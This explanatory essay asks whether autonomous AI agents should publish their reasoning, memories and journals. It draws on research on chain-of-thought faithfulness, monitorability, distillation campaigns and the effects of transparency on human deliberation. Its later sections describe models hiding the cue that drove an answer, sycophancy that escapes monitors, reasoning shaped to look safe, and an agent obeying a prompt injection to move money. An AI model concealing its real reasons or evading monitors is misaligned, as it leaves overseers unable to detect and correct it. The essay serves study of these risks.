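# Should autonomous AI agents publish their reasoning and journals online?

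## What an autonomous agent can publish about itself

An autonomous agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and takes many actions without a person approving each one. Companies and hobbyists use agents to write software, answer mail, look after websites and post on social networks, sometimes for days. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, pays for it and is responsible for it. Agents produce a lot of text as they work, which operators usually keep to themselves, but some put it online. Cameron (2026), in *Central*, describes an agent on the social network Bluesky that publishes its memories, its passing thoughts and a log of its development as separate kinds of public record.

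Whether other operators should do the same depends a good deal on which text they would publish. People loosely use the phrase an agent's "thoughts" for several documents that have different writers and purposes.

### How an agent works

An autonomous agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send an email on its own, so separate software does these things for it. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes how this happens in one group of agents. The software sends the model a prompt that describes its situation and lists the available tools, such as typing text, clicking a point on the screen or sending a message. The model replies in a fixed format that selects a tool. The software carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt. The cycle repeats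 until someone stops it.

A model receives only the text that the software includes in each prompt, and the prompt's maximum length is called the context window. An agent that runs for days will produce more text than fits, so it writes notes that the software includes in later prompts, as in the AI Village. Here, "memory" means only these notes.

Most current models also write working text, called the chain of thought, before they act. It improves results on hard tasks because the model can try, check and discard approaches before committing to one. In an agent, it can appear before the first action and again between tool calls, so an hour's work may contain dozens of separate passages.

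### One email, five records

Suppose a local history society has an agent that handles its inbox and website. A member writes that the site lists the October talk at 7 pm, but the speaker told her 7.30. She adds that she will miss it because she is going into hospital. The agent reads the message, checks the society's calendar, finds 7.30 there, changes one line in the file behind the events page and replies to her. This task can leave five records.

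| Record | Who writes it | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model | Before and between actions | The model itself, as material for its next step |
| Provider's summary | Usually a second model, run by the company that supplies the first | While the chain of thought is under way, or just after | The operator |
| Action log | The software around the model | At each action | The operator, for tracing faults |
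| Memory record | The agent | At the end of a stretch of work | The same agent, later |
| Journal | The agent | Afterwards, perhaps that evening | Readers |

The chain of thought would be the longest and least tidy of the five. It might cover whether an ordinary member has the standing to correct the page, whether the email could be a hoax, whether to ask the secretary first, and whether the reply should mention the hospital. The provider's summary might reduce this to a sentence about checking the email against the calendar, leaving out the possible hoax and the question of asking the secretary. The action log would contain times, tool names, the old and new lines of the file, and the full text of the reply, but no reasons. The memory record might contain a note that the calendar is more reliable than the events page, and another that this member is in hospital in October. The journal might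 contain a pleasant paragraph about an observant reader.

Of the five, only the action log is recorded by ordinary software rather than composed by a language model. It can have gaps if the software fails to capture something. Cameron, who also wants reasoning published, describes tool calls as "arguably more important to monitor than anything else". The term "reasoning trace" is ambiguous, since people use it for a stored copy of either the chain of thought or the summary.

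In practice, material from different rows of the table can also be mixed together. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, several recent models can write a "progress update" between tool calls, telling the person watching what the model has just found and what it will do next. These updates come back in the same kind of block as the reasoning. If the operator has asked for summaries, both arrive as summarised text and the operator cannot tell them apart. A public feed built on that setting could look like one stream of thought but contain summaries of both reasoning and messages written for an audience.

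### Why public "thoughts" are usually summaries

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, and hid that text from users. The launch post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives monitoring as the main reason. A developer can search a chain of thought for signs of problems such as the model manipulating a user, but this works only if training has not taught the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. OpenAI therefore chose not to train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users. The resulting text may contain things a company would rather not show its customers, and OpenAI did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users". It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It conceded that hiding the text had disadvantages, and offered a model-written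 summary instead.

OpenAI cited "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding o1's reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI feared rivals would train on the reasoning. He disliked the decision because developers were paying for text they could not inspect.

OpenAI's monitoring argument counts against having agents think in public. If outsiders can read the raw text, the company behind the model has a motive to clean it up, and cleaned-up text is poorer evidence of what the model is doing. But the argument also depends, as OpenAI openly stated, on the chain of thought being faithful, meaning that it states the factors that produced the action. Experiments have only partly supported this assumption.

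Anthropic and Google also replaced their models' full reasoning with summaries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Developers protested when Google made the change to Gemini. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Google's Logan Kilpatrick calls the change "purely cosmetic" and says that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app.

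By late 2026, withholding raw reasoning had become normal among the largest American providers. Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. Its newest models return no readable reasoning unless the operator asks, and then they return a summary written by a different model. The model that did the reasoning never receives that summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with raw reasoning unavailable and summaries on request. Vercel, which offers access to many companies' models, documents the summary option for OpenAI's models with GPT-6 Astra as its example. Google returns only summaries, and only when the developer turns them on. xAI returns grok-4.7's reasoning in encrypted form, though it also offered readable summaries for grok-4.3.

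All four companies give the operator encrypted copies of the model's reasoning. The operator cannot read them but sends them back with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off. An operator who posts a complete session file online also posts these encrypted blocks. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which researchers decoded such blocks from public files and found personal data and login credentials in them.

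Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse if an operator tries to get around these limits by telling the agent to write out its reasoning in its reply. An explanation written after the event would also be a journal entry rather than raw reasoning. Using a different model is more reliable. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, the guide of another reseller, states that most models and providers still make their reasoning available. The choice of model therefore largely determines whether an operator has any raw reasoning to publish.

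### Copying by rival developers

Willison's guess about competitors has since become the providers' stated policy. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but a rival can do it without permission. Reasoning is especially useful for this because the student model gets the steps as well as the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts the use of chain-of-thought text among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents the protection of exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises a test the company ran, in which student models learned coding and defensive security work better from exact traces than from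 high-level summaries.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which yields training data without access to the real chain of thought. In a later phase of its campaign, Moonshot AI tried to reconstruct Claude's actual reasoning traces. OpenAI and Google reported extraction attempts in the same month as Anthropic's report, according to Just Security. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation and listed the extraction of reasoning among their more advanced tactics. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published that month, describes an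 operation that had been getting the company's models to reveal protected reasoning since July without breaking any encryption.

The providers have responded by making protected reasoning harder to extract. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract it from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. One of Anthropic's measures, which it explains on a help page, stops many customers from editing the conversation around a block of reasoning. Such editing is a known way to extract reasoning, but it also has legitimate uses.

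According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the providers' word "theft" is wrong for distillation, because a distiller sees only the model's outputs and never breaks in to take its weights or source code. The history society's agent might produce a few thousand stretches of reasoning in a year, a trivial number next to the 16 million exchanges in these campaigns. But a provider cannot easily write a rule for that one agent, and a thousand such feeds would make a free archive that distillers could use without fraudulent accounts. Summaries are a smaller worry for the provider, if OpenAI's test is a guide, because they teach a student model less.

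O'Shei objects to the whole policy on behalf of operators, arguing that they pay for the reasoning, that it is often the first sign an agent has gone wrong, and that hiding it lets a bad run continue for longer. That seems right, but it only supports letting operators read the raw text, which they can do without publishing it online.

### Four choices, and the case on each side

"Publishing" therefore involves four decisions. The operator has to choose which of the five records to release. It also has to choose who can read them: only the operator, a vetted outsider such as an auditor or a researcher who has applied and accepted conditions (gated access), or everyone. The third decision is when to release them. A live feed lets a watcher raise the alarm while the agent is still working, whereas a delay of a day or a month leaves time to remove names and passwords. The fourth is who or what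 selects the entries. If the agent picks the day's highlights for its journal, a reader can infer nothing from the absence of a mishap, but if software posts every entry automatically, a reader can at least notice a missing hour. The history society could give its full action log to an auditor a week late with members' names removed, or let the agent post a diary to the world each evening. Both would count as openness, but they differ on all four decisions.

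One argument for publication is that outsiders may notice errors or misconduct that the operator has no time or wish to look for. Researchers would gain records of agents doing real work over long periods, which laboratory tests seldom provide. Someone whom an agent has harmed or misled could find out what it did and raise it with the operator. Cameron adds that reasoning helps people understand how an agent came to do what it did. An agent could also build a reputation through a long public record, which people could consult before trusting the agent.

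However, an agent's working text contains whatever information the agent handled, including passwords, clients' affairs and a member's hospital stay, and nobody can withdraw the text once others have copied it. Someone who learns from it what the agent remembers and how it weighs requests can write an email that the agent will take as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. An agent that writes for an audience may also make its record more agreeable to read but less useful as evidence, and a reader who saw only the public version could not tell that this had happened.

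## What public deliberation does to people who must reason in the open

Economists and psychologists have studied for decades how an audience changes the work of people who advise, forecast or sit on committees. People whose work others can inspect have a reason to prepare better. Economists call this the discipline effect. They also have a reason to say what listeners expect a capable person to say, even when their own evidence suggests something else. This is the conformity effect. Both effects can come from the same wish to look competent, so the same audience can produce both in one person.

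### How an honest adviser comes to hide evidence

Suppose a client must choose between options A and B, and everyone knows that A is right 70% of the time. The client asks an adviser, who studies the case and gets a signal, which is private evidence pointing to A or B. Half of all advisers are competent, and their signal is always right. The other half are incompetent, and their signal is right half the time. No adviser knows which group they belong to.

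Suppose 200 such advisers each face a separate choice, and A is right in 140 cases and B in 60. The 100 competent advisers get 70 signals for A and 30 for B, all correct. The 100 incompetent ones get 50 of each, and 15 of their 50 B signals happen to be correct. B is therefore the right answer for 45 of the 80 advisers with a B signal, or 56%, so those advisers should say B.

Now suppose that the client takes every report as honest and never finds out which option was right. Of the 120 advisers with an A signal, 70 (58%) are competent. Of the 80 with a B signal, only 30 (37.5%) are. The client can reasonably think better of advisers who say A, because A is usually right and so someone who is always right will usually say A. But an adviser who cares only about the client's opinion now does better by saying A whatever the evidence. This incentive remains even as other advisers give in to it,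 because as long as only people with a B signal ever say B, the client will put the chance that someone who says B is competent at 37.5%. Once everyone says A, the client gets the right answer 70% of the time instead of 75% and learns nothing about who is competent.

Honesty is again the adviser's best strategy if the client sees how things turn out. When everyone reports honestly, 150 of the 200 reports are right, and 100 of those come from competent advisers, so a right answer gets a rating of two thirds. A wrong answer gets zero, because competent advisers are never wrong. An adviser with a B signal has a 56% chance of being right if they say B and 44% if they say A. Multiplying each chance by two thirds gives the expected rating, which is higher for B.

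| An adviser whose signal points to B | Rating if the client sees only the report | Average rating if the client also sees the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Says B | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Says A | 58.3% | 29.2% |

By the same arithmetic, the adviser does better by being honest if the client learns the result in more than five cases out of seven, or about 71%, and better by bluffing if the client learns it less often.

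### When seeing the result is not enough

Prat (2005) shows in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that visible outcomes don't always keep advisers honest. Prat's main comparison is between an employer who sees only the outcome and one who also sees the action.

In Prat's leading example, a competent expert is better than an incompetent one at recognising only one of two situations. A fund manager, for instance, might choose each year between shares and bonds. Shares boom in half of all years, and bonds are the right choice in the rest. A competent manager always recognises a coming boom, but in other years has information no better than a coin toss. An incompetent manager's information is no better than a coin toss in any year. Half of managers are competent, and again none of them knows whether they are.

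Suppose investors can see both what a manager bought and how it turned out, and expect managers to act on their evidence. Buying shares before a boom raises the manager's rating to two thirds, and missing a boom lowers it to zero. In a year without a boom, the rating stays at one half whatever the manager bought, because competence made no difference. Buying shares can therefore raise the rating but never lower it. Managers whose evidence points to bonds will buy shares anyway, so they make the right choice for investors only half the time.

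If the investors see only whether the choice succeeded, success raises the manager's rating to 3/5 and failure lowers it to 2/5. The manager therefore does best by following the signal, which makes success most likely. The investors get the right choice 5/8 of the time and also learn something about the manager.

Prat derives the exact condition that separates the two cases. Showing the action does no harm, and helps an employer tell good experts from bad, as long as neither signal is much stronger evidence of the expert's ability than the other. The 70/30 example meets this condition because competent advisers are equally good at spotting A and B, which is why advisers there stayed honest when both the report and the outcome were visible.

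Prat also considers outcomes that emerge late or only in part, such as those of a health reform that takes years to show results. An employer who is more likely to see the outcome can safely see more of the action, so nobody should reveal a decision before its consequences are visible. Prat notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to the papers behind a decision until the government has carried it out. In finance, pension fund investors discuss strategy directly with their managers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns, and the pension funds have done worse. Prat says only that this is consistent with the theory, and the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

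Even an expert who always picks the most likely answer may serve an employer badly. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that letting the employer see outcomes can leave the employer worse off when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Someone who is 90% sure that a file is a duplicate will be right more often by deleting it, but the file's owner may still prefer to keep it, because losing a unique file is worse than storing a duplicate.

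### What happened when the Federal Reserve's transcripts came to light

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the archives held typed transcripts of every meeting. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, with a five-year delay. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

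The change came as a surprise and had nothing to do with how members were debating, so it makes a good natural experiment. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared transcripts from the four years before and the four years after it, following the 19 people who were members at the time. They analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members give descriptions of the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, they discuss what to do about interest rates, mostly reacting to a proposal from the chairman.

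The researchers counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also measured which subjects each member covered, using a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They used those subjects to estimate how likely it was that a member was going along with Greenspan's proposal.

In the interest rate discussion, the average member spoke 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. That looks like people reading prepared remarks. But the economy also changed over those eight years, and the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans. The public already knows a good deal about a veteran's ability, so a newcomer has more to gain or lose from a public record. The table gives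 the extra change for a member with 20 fewer years of experience, as a percentage of the average before the change.

| Part of the meeting | Measure | Extra change among newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| State of the economy | Numbers mentioned | about +50% |
| State of the economy | Share of time on data | +24% |
| Interest rates | Numbers mentioned | +78% |
| Interest rates | Statements made | −34% |
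| Interest rates | Questions asked | −52% |
| Interest rates | Estimated probability of not dissenting | +3.5% |

Newcomers also covered a wider range of subjects than their colleagues in the first part and a narrower range in the second. So they seem to have prepared more and then taken fewer risks in the debate. This fits the theory fairly well, because economists expect people who don't know how good they are to conform. Experts who do know may instead exaggerate their disagreements to look confident.

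Some of these results are stronger than others. As a check, the researchers reran the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990. None of the effects in the table was statistically significant at this false date. But the estimate for numbers mentioned in the first part was 47.5%, almost as large as the real estimate, so the real estimate is weak evidence of extra preparation. The rise in numbers during the interest rate discussion is more convincing, since the false date produced a fall. The drop in dissent is small and loses statistical significance when the topic model uses 70 topics instead of 40.

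To judge the overall effect, the researchers measured how much the subjects a member raised turned up in colleagues' later remarks. By this measure, newcomers' influence on the committee's next meeting rose by 1% to 5.5%, and their influence on Greenspan's remarks rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity, though they don't claim that interest rate decisions improved. Their conclusion assumes that colleagues took up a subject because the newcomer had said something informative about it, but colleagues might also have taken it up because it was safe.

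Hansen and colleagues recommend publishing the parts of a meeting where people present prepared work and keeping private the parts where they think aloud. They cite the Bank of England, whose rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements on the next. The Bank publishes transcripts of only the second day, eight years later.

### Who the audience is, and when people learn of it

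Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to somebody. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when this expectation reduces people's biases, doesn't change them, or makes them worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't help. Accountability helps only when it applies before people make up their minds, they respect the audience but don't know its views, and they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

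An earlier experiment shows why these conditions matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and affirmative action. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify them to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone whose opinions they didn't know. Participants also wrote down their private thoughts on each issue, before or after they gave their views. Two coders scored these notes from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how far the writer recognised different sides of the issue and connected them.

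Among people who wrote their notes before giving their views, those who expected to face a stranger with unknown views scored 2.05 for complexity, against 1.56 for the anonymous group. People who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated views towards the listener's. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.8, those who expected a liberal about 5.5, and those who expected a conservative about 4.4. People who had already given their views didn't shift them, but their notes became more one-sided. Complexity was 1.64 in the anonymous group, 1.39 among those who expected a stranger with unknown views, and 1.32 among those who expected a liberal.

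These differences are modest, and the participants expected a conversation, not publication. The change in the notes is still notable because the experimenters had promised to keep them confidential and share only the stated views with the other participant. Expecting to defend their conclusions changed how participants reasoned in private.

Outside psychology laboratories, the results look less encouraging. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over accurate information. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that forecasters who answered for both their methods and their results were more accurate than those who answered for their methods alone, although answering for methods did make people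 better at sharing knowledge. The finding about accuracy fits the adviser example, where the client needed to see the outcome before the report was much use.

### Reasons that outsiders cannot follow

All of this assumes an audience that can understand the reasoning. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that it often can't. Nguyen starts from an argument the philosopher Onora O'Neill made in her 2002 Reith Lectures, that people who know everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". On O'Neill's account, experts act as before but invent more presentable reasons.

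Nguyen goes further, arguing that experts may stop doing things they can't justify to a lay audience. For example, Charity Navigator, which rates American charities for donors, relied for years mainly on how little each charity spent on its own running costs. This measure was easy to understand and sounded sensible, but charities competing for better ratings cut staff and administration so much that their work suffered. Nguyen also argues that a group that must explain itself to strangers may stop acting on "intimate reasons", which only make sense to people with a particular shared experience, such as living under a certain kind of oppression.

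Nguyen doesn't want to abolish transparency, because it also exposes bias and corruption. It is most justified when the people under scrutiny are likely to be corrupt and their overseers are careful and well-intentioned. It does the most harm when skilled, well-meaning people answer to a careless or hostile public. Showing one's work to fellow experts is less intrusive than showing it to everyone.

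One possible reply is that a large public knows more than any expert. Nguyen considers the political theorist Hélène Landemore's version of this argument, and answers that a crowd still has to recognise a good solution, while most people are not experts on most things. This is a good objection to putting expert questions to a vote, but a weaker one to letting people look for mistakes, because one reader who understands the subject can find an error and explain it to the rest.

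*Academia is Surveillance* is a more personal reply, by a researcher who has publicly campaigned for open science. The researcher says Nguyen's paper helped explain why they find transparency frightening, but still calls for much more of it. They accept the harms Nguyen describes and think the benefits outweigh them, because science can't work without transparency. This argument is strongest in fields like science, where many readers are experts.

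### Which premises hold for AI agents

The people in these studies wanted something from their audience. In the 1989 experiment, people who expected to justify themselves reported more nervousness and embarrassment than the anonymous group. An agent has no career to protect, and there is no good reason to assume it feels shame. If feelings like these caused all the problems, an agent could reason in public without ill effects.

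But the adviser example applies even without feelings, because it requires only a process that makes a report more common when it wins more approval. Training can be such a process. Human raters or other models score a model's outputs, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. If the scores cover its written reasoning and the scorer can't check the outcome, the model can learn to say A for the same reason the adviser did. OpenAI tried to avoid this by not training o1's chain of thought to please users. In the 1989 experiment, pressure on the public answer also changed the private notes, which suggests that this precaution may not be enough, at least if models resemble people in this respect.

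An operator can produce a similar effect without any training. If readers dislike a post, the operator may rewrite the agent's instructions, delete a memory record or switch to another model. After a year, the agents still posting will tend to be the ones whose records people liked. A model might also adapt its writing simply because its prompt mentions readers. Experiments can test this directly.

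There is less reason to expect the discipline effect in agents. The committee's newcomers had to give up time to prepare, and a public record made that more worthwhile. An agent gives up no personal time, and how much work it does depends largely on its training, its instructions and how much computing the operator will pay for. Publication could still discipline the operator, who does have a reputation. The history society, for example, might test its agent more carefully if members could read the log.

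Timing probably matters for agents as well. An agent writes its chain of thought before it acts, the stage at which people were more self-critical if they didn't know their audience's views. It writes its journal afterwards, when people mostly defended themselves. If agents behave similarly, the journal is the record most likely to contain excuses. An agent whose followers reply to it every day can also learn their views, and people who knew their audience's views shifted their own opinions to match.

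The pressure to conform also depends on whether readers can check the agent's choices. Members will find out whether the October talk began at 7.30, so a guess that merely sounds right will damage the agent's credibility. The pressure would be strongest in judgement calls that nobody can ever settle, such as whether the agent should have asked the secretary before changing the page. Delaying the record until after the talk would not relieve that pressure.

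## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows what drove an action

People usually read an agent's chain of thought to learn why the agent did something. The text shows this only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the action. Researchers can rarely check faithfulness directly, because nobody knows the true cause of most of what a model does. Since 2023, they have instead introduced a cause themselves and checked whether the text mentions it.

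### The planted-hint test

The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* gives an example in which a Stanford professor indicates that the answer is A. Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so if the model switches to A, the hint is probably the reason. The experimenter then takes the questions where the model switched to the hinted answer and counts how many of their chains of thought mention the hint.

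Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, then answers them again with a hint that always points to an option it didn't choose the first time. It switches to the hinted option in 30 cases and to one of the other two options in 10. Some switches would happen without a hint because answers vary a little between runs. The two unhinted options drew about five switches each this way, so the hinted option probably did too. That leaves about 25 switches caused by the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those, the model is faithful 40% of the time. In the other 15, the reasoning gives a plausible argument for the hinted option without mentioning the hint.

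Turpin and colleagues introduced the design that later experiments followed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, which changed the answers but never appeared in the reasoning. Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models like o1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In their best-known result, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, acknowledged the hints 39% of the time.

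That figure depends heavily on how mentions of the hint are counted. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods on 10,276 chains of thought from 12 downloadable models, where a hint had influenced the answer in every case. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful, a keyword search followed by a check with language models rated 82.6% faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 judging alone rated 69.7% faithful. For one model, the methods differed by 30.6 percentage points.

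The appendix to *Lie to Me* (2026) lists the phrases that one such keyword search looks for, including any statement that a professor says or believes something. A chain of thought that mentioned the professor's opinion only to dismiss it would match and so count as faithful. A single percentage, including the well-known 39%, therefore doesn't mean much on its own.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and one of them bears directly on publishing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model, and checked whether the chain of thought and the answer that followed mentioned the hint. Only the chain of thought mentioned it in 55.4% of cases, only the answer in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%. The hint therefore appeared in about 88% of the chains of thought but only a third of the answers, so people who read only the answers would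 have missed its influence in about two-thirds of cases.

Models also produce unfaithful reasoning when researchers have planted nothing to influence the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined, among other things, answers that a model reached through a plainly illogical step it did not acknowledge. Human checkers confirmed such a step in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 5 of 114 when the same model used its thinking mode, and in 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1. When the researchers asked the models to grade their own reasoning in a separate conversation, the models flagged an illogical step in all 20 cases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its thinking mode, this is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model knew its reasoning was illogical, because it also flagged 40 of the 56 questions where the checkers had confirmed no such step.

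### What a missing mention proves

The hint test counts every chain of thought that leaves out the hint as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because a model's computation runs through many parts of the network at once and any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. Many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, more than half in some models. Models also mentioned the hint far more often when they could use more computation to answer.

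They are probably right about the word "faithful", but that helps a public reader less. Suppose the history society's agent moves a talk because an email claims to come from the chairman, but its chain of thought discusses only the calendar. Every sentence in it could be true, and members would still misunderstand why the talk was moved.

The test may also be growing less useful as models change. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used planted clues "substantially less frequently" than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which leaves few switched answers to examine. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post that quotes this finding, disputes that such tests have stopped being useful.

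### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can use a professor's opinion without working anything out, so it has no need to write about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models questions they could not otherwise answer, along with clues that in some cases took written working to exploit. According to METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had done so. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise?* reports a similar pattern in eleven models. They readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but had to write out their reasoning when a hint required computation.

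*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, attributes this to how the models work. Nearly all leading models are Transformers. For each token (a word or word fragment) that a Transformer writes, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the chain of thought.

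Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a mere propensity to do so, which a model could lose. Models often describe their misbehaviour explicitly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that has fallen for a prompt injection writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A public reader would want to see that sentence. But following a website's instruction to move money takes little thought, so the agent may have written it out of habit, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of this openness is habit.

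Korbak and colleagues point out that even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning to complete a task, the written part might look harmless while an incriminating part stays inside the network. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between process, the steps a model took, and influence, why it gave the answer it did. The history society's agent might need to write out its working to reconcile two conflicting calendars, but not need to write that it believed one correspondent because she sounded sure of herself. Outsiders worried about manipulation need to find that kind of influence.

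### Measuring what a monitor can detect

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured monitorability, which is how well a language model acting as a monitor can use an agent's written reasoning to predict what the agent is doing. It did not test whether the reasoning is a true account of the computation. Monitorability is an easier standard to meet, because a rambling and incomplete chain of thought passes if it contains one detail that reveals what the agent is doing.

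OpenAI built 13 evaluations. Some change one thing in the agent's situation and check whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed, as the hint test does. Others use questions with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and check whether the monitor can tell which solution the model used. The rest concern something the researchers can verify independently, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task.

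In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. An operator could run a smaller model for longer instead of a larger one that thinks briefly, and get similar ability with more readable reasoning, although this uses more compute. An operator who plans to publish the reasoning might choose to do this.

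Monitors did worst on a task about sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and could detect very little of it from the reasoning. This is a particular problem for public agents, which might try to please their followers.

The position paper considered whether developers should show reasoning to users, who could then report problems, and declined to recommend it either way. It raised the same concern OpenAI had when it hid o1's reasoning, that developers would face pressure to make the text "look safe". It also warns that people who rate a model's outputs may be swayed by reasoning they can see, and their ratings then go into training even if the developer never scores the reasoning itself. A provider that trained on public reactions to many agents' published reasoning would create the same problem, though an operator who posts one agent's thoughts does not.

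### Newer models leave more unwritten

In December 2025 OpenAI found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, had not made reasoning much harder to monitor. OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, is more pessimistic. It tracks two warning signs. The first is how much a model can do without a chain of thought, which better basic training and some design changes increase. The second is how far a model can control what its chain of thought contains, which reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

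draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the first link. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the lower it gets, the more work a model can do without writing. The post also cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before producing a token. If that is right, Astra can take more steps between one written word and the next, and the argument from necessity covers fewer tasks.

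Astra scores lower on OpenAI's standard tests of monitorability than earlier models did, according to an OpenAI document quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report such results. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the UK AI Security Institute sees a similar trend across frontier models.

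The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three test models, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had compressed it. It may not work on the largest models.

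Readers of a public feed would want to know how monitorable the underlying model is, but this information is hard to find. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators, covering the quality of the reasoning and how much that reasoning helps a monitor. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four.

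### Choices that come before the reasoning

A chain of thought can be clear and relevant but not explain the model's choice, because the model had already settled on its answer before writing it. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads the network's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes as it runs. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one way to build a probe for yes-or-no questions. The researchers record the activity at the last token before the model starts to reason, then average it separately over the questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". They score a new question by how closely its activity lines up with the difference between the two averages.

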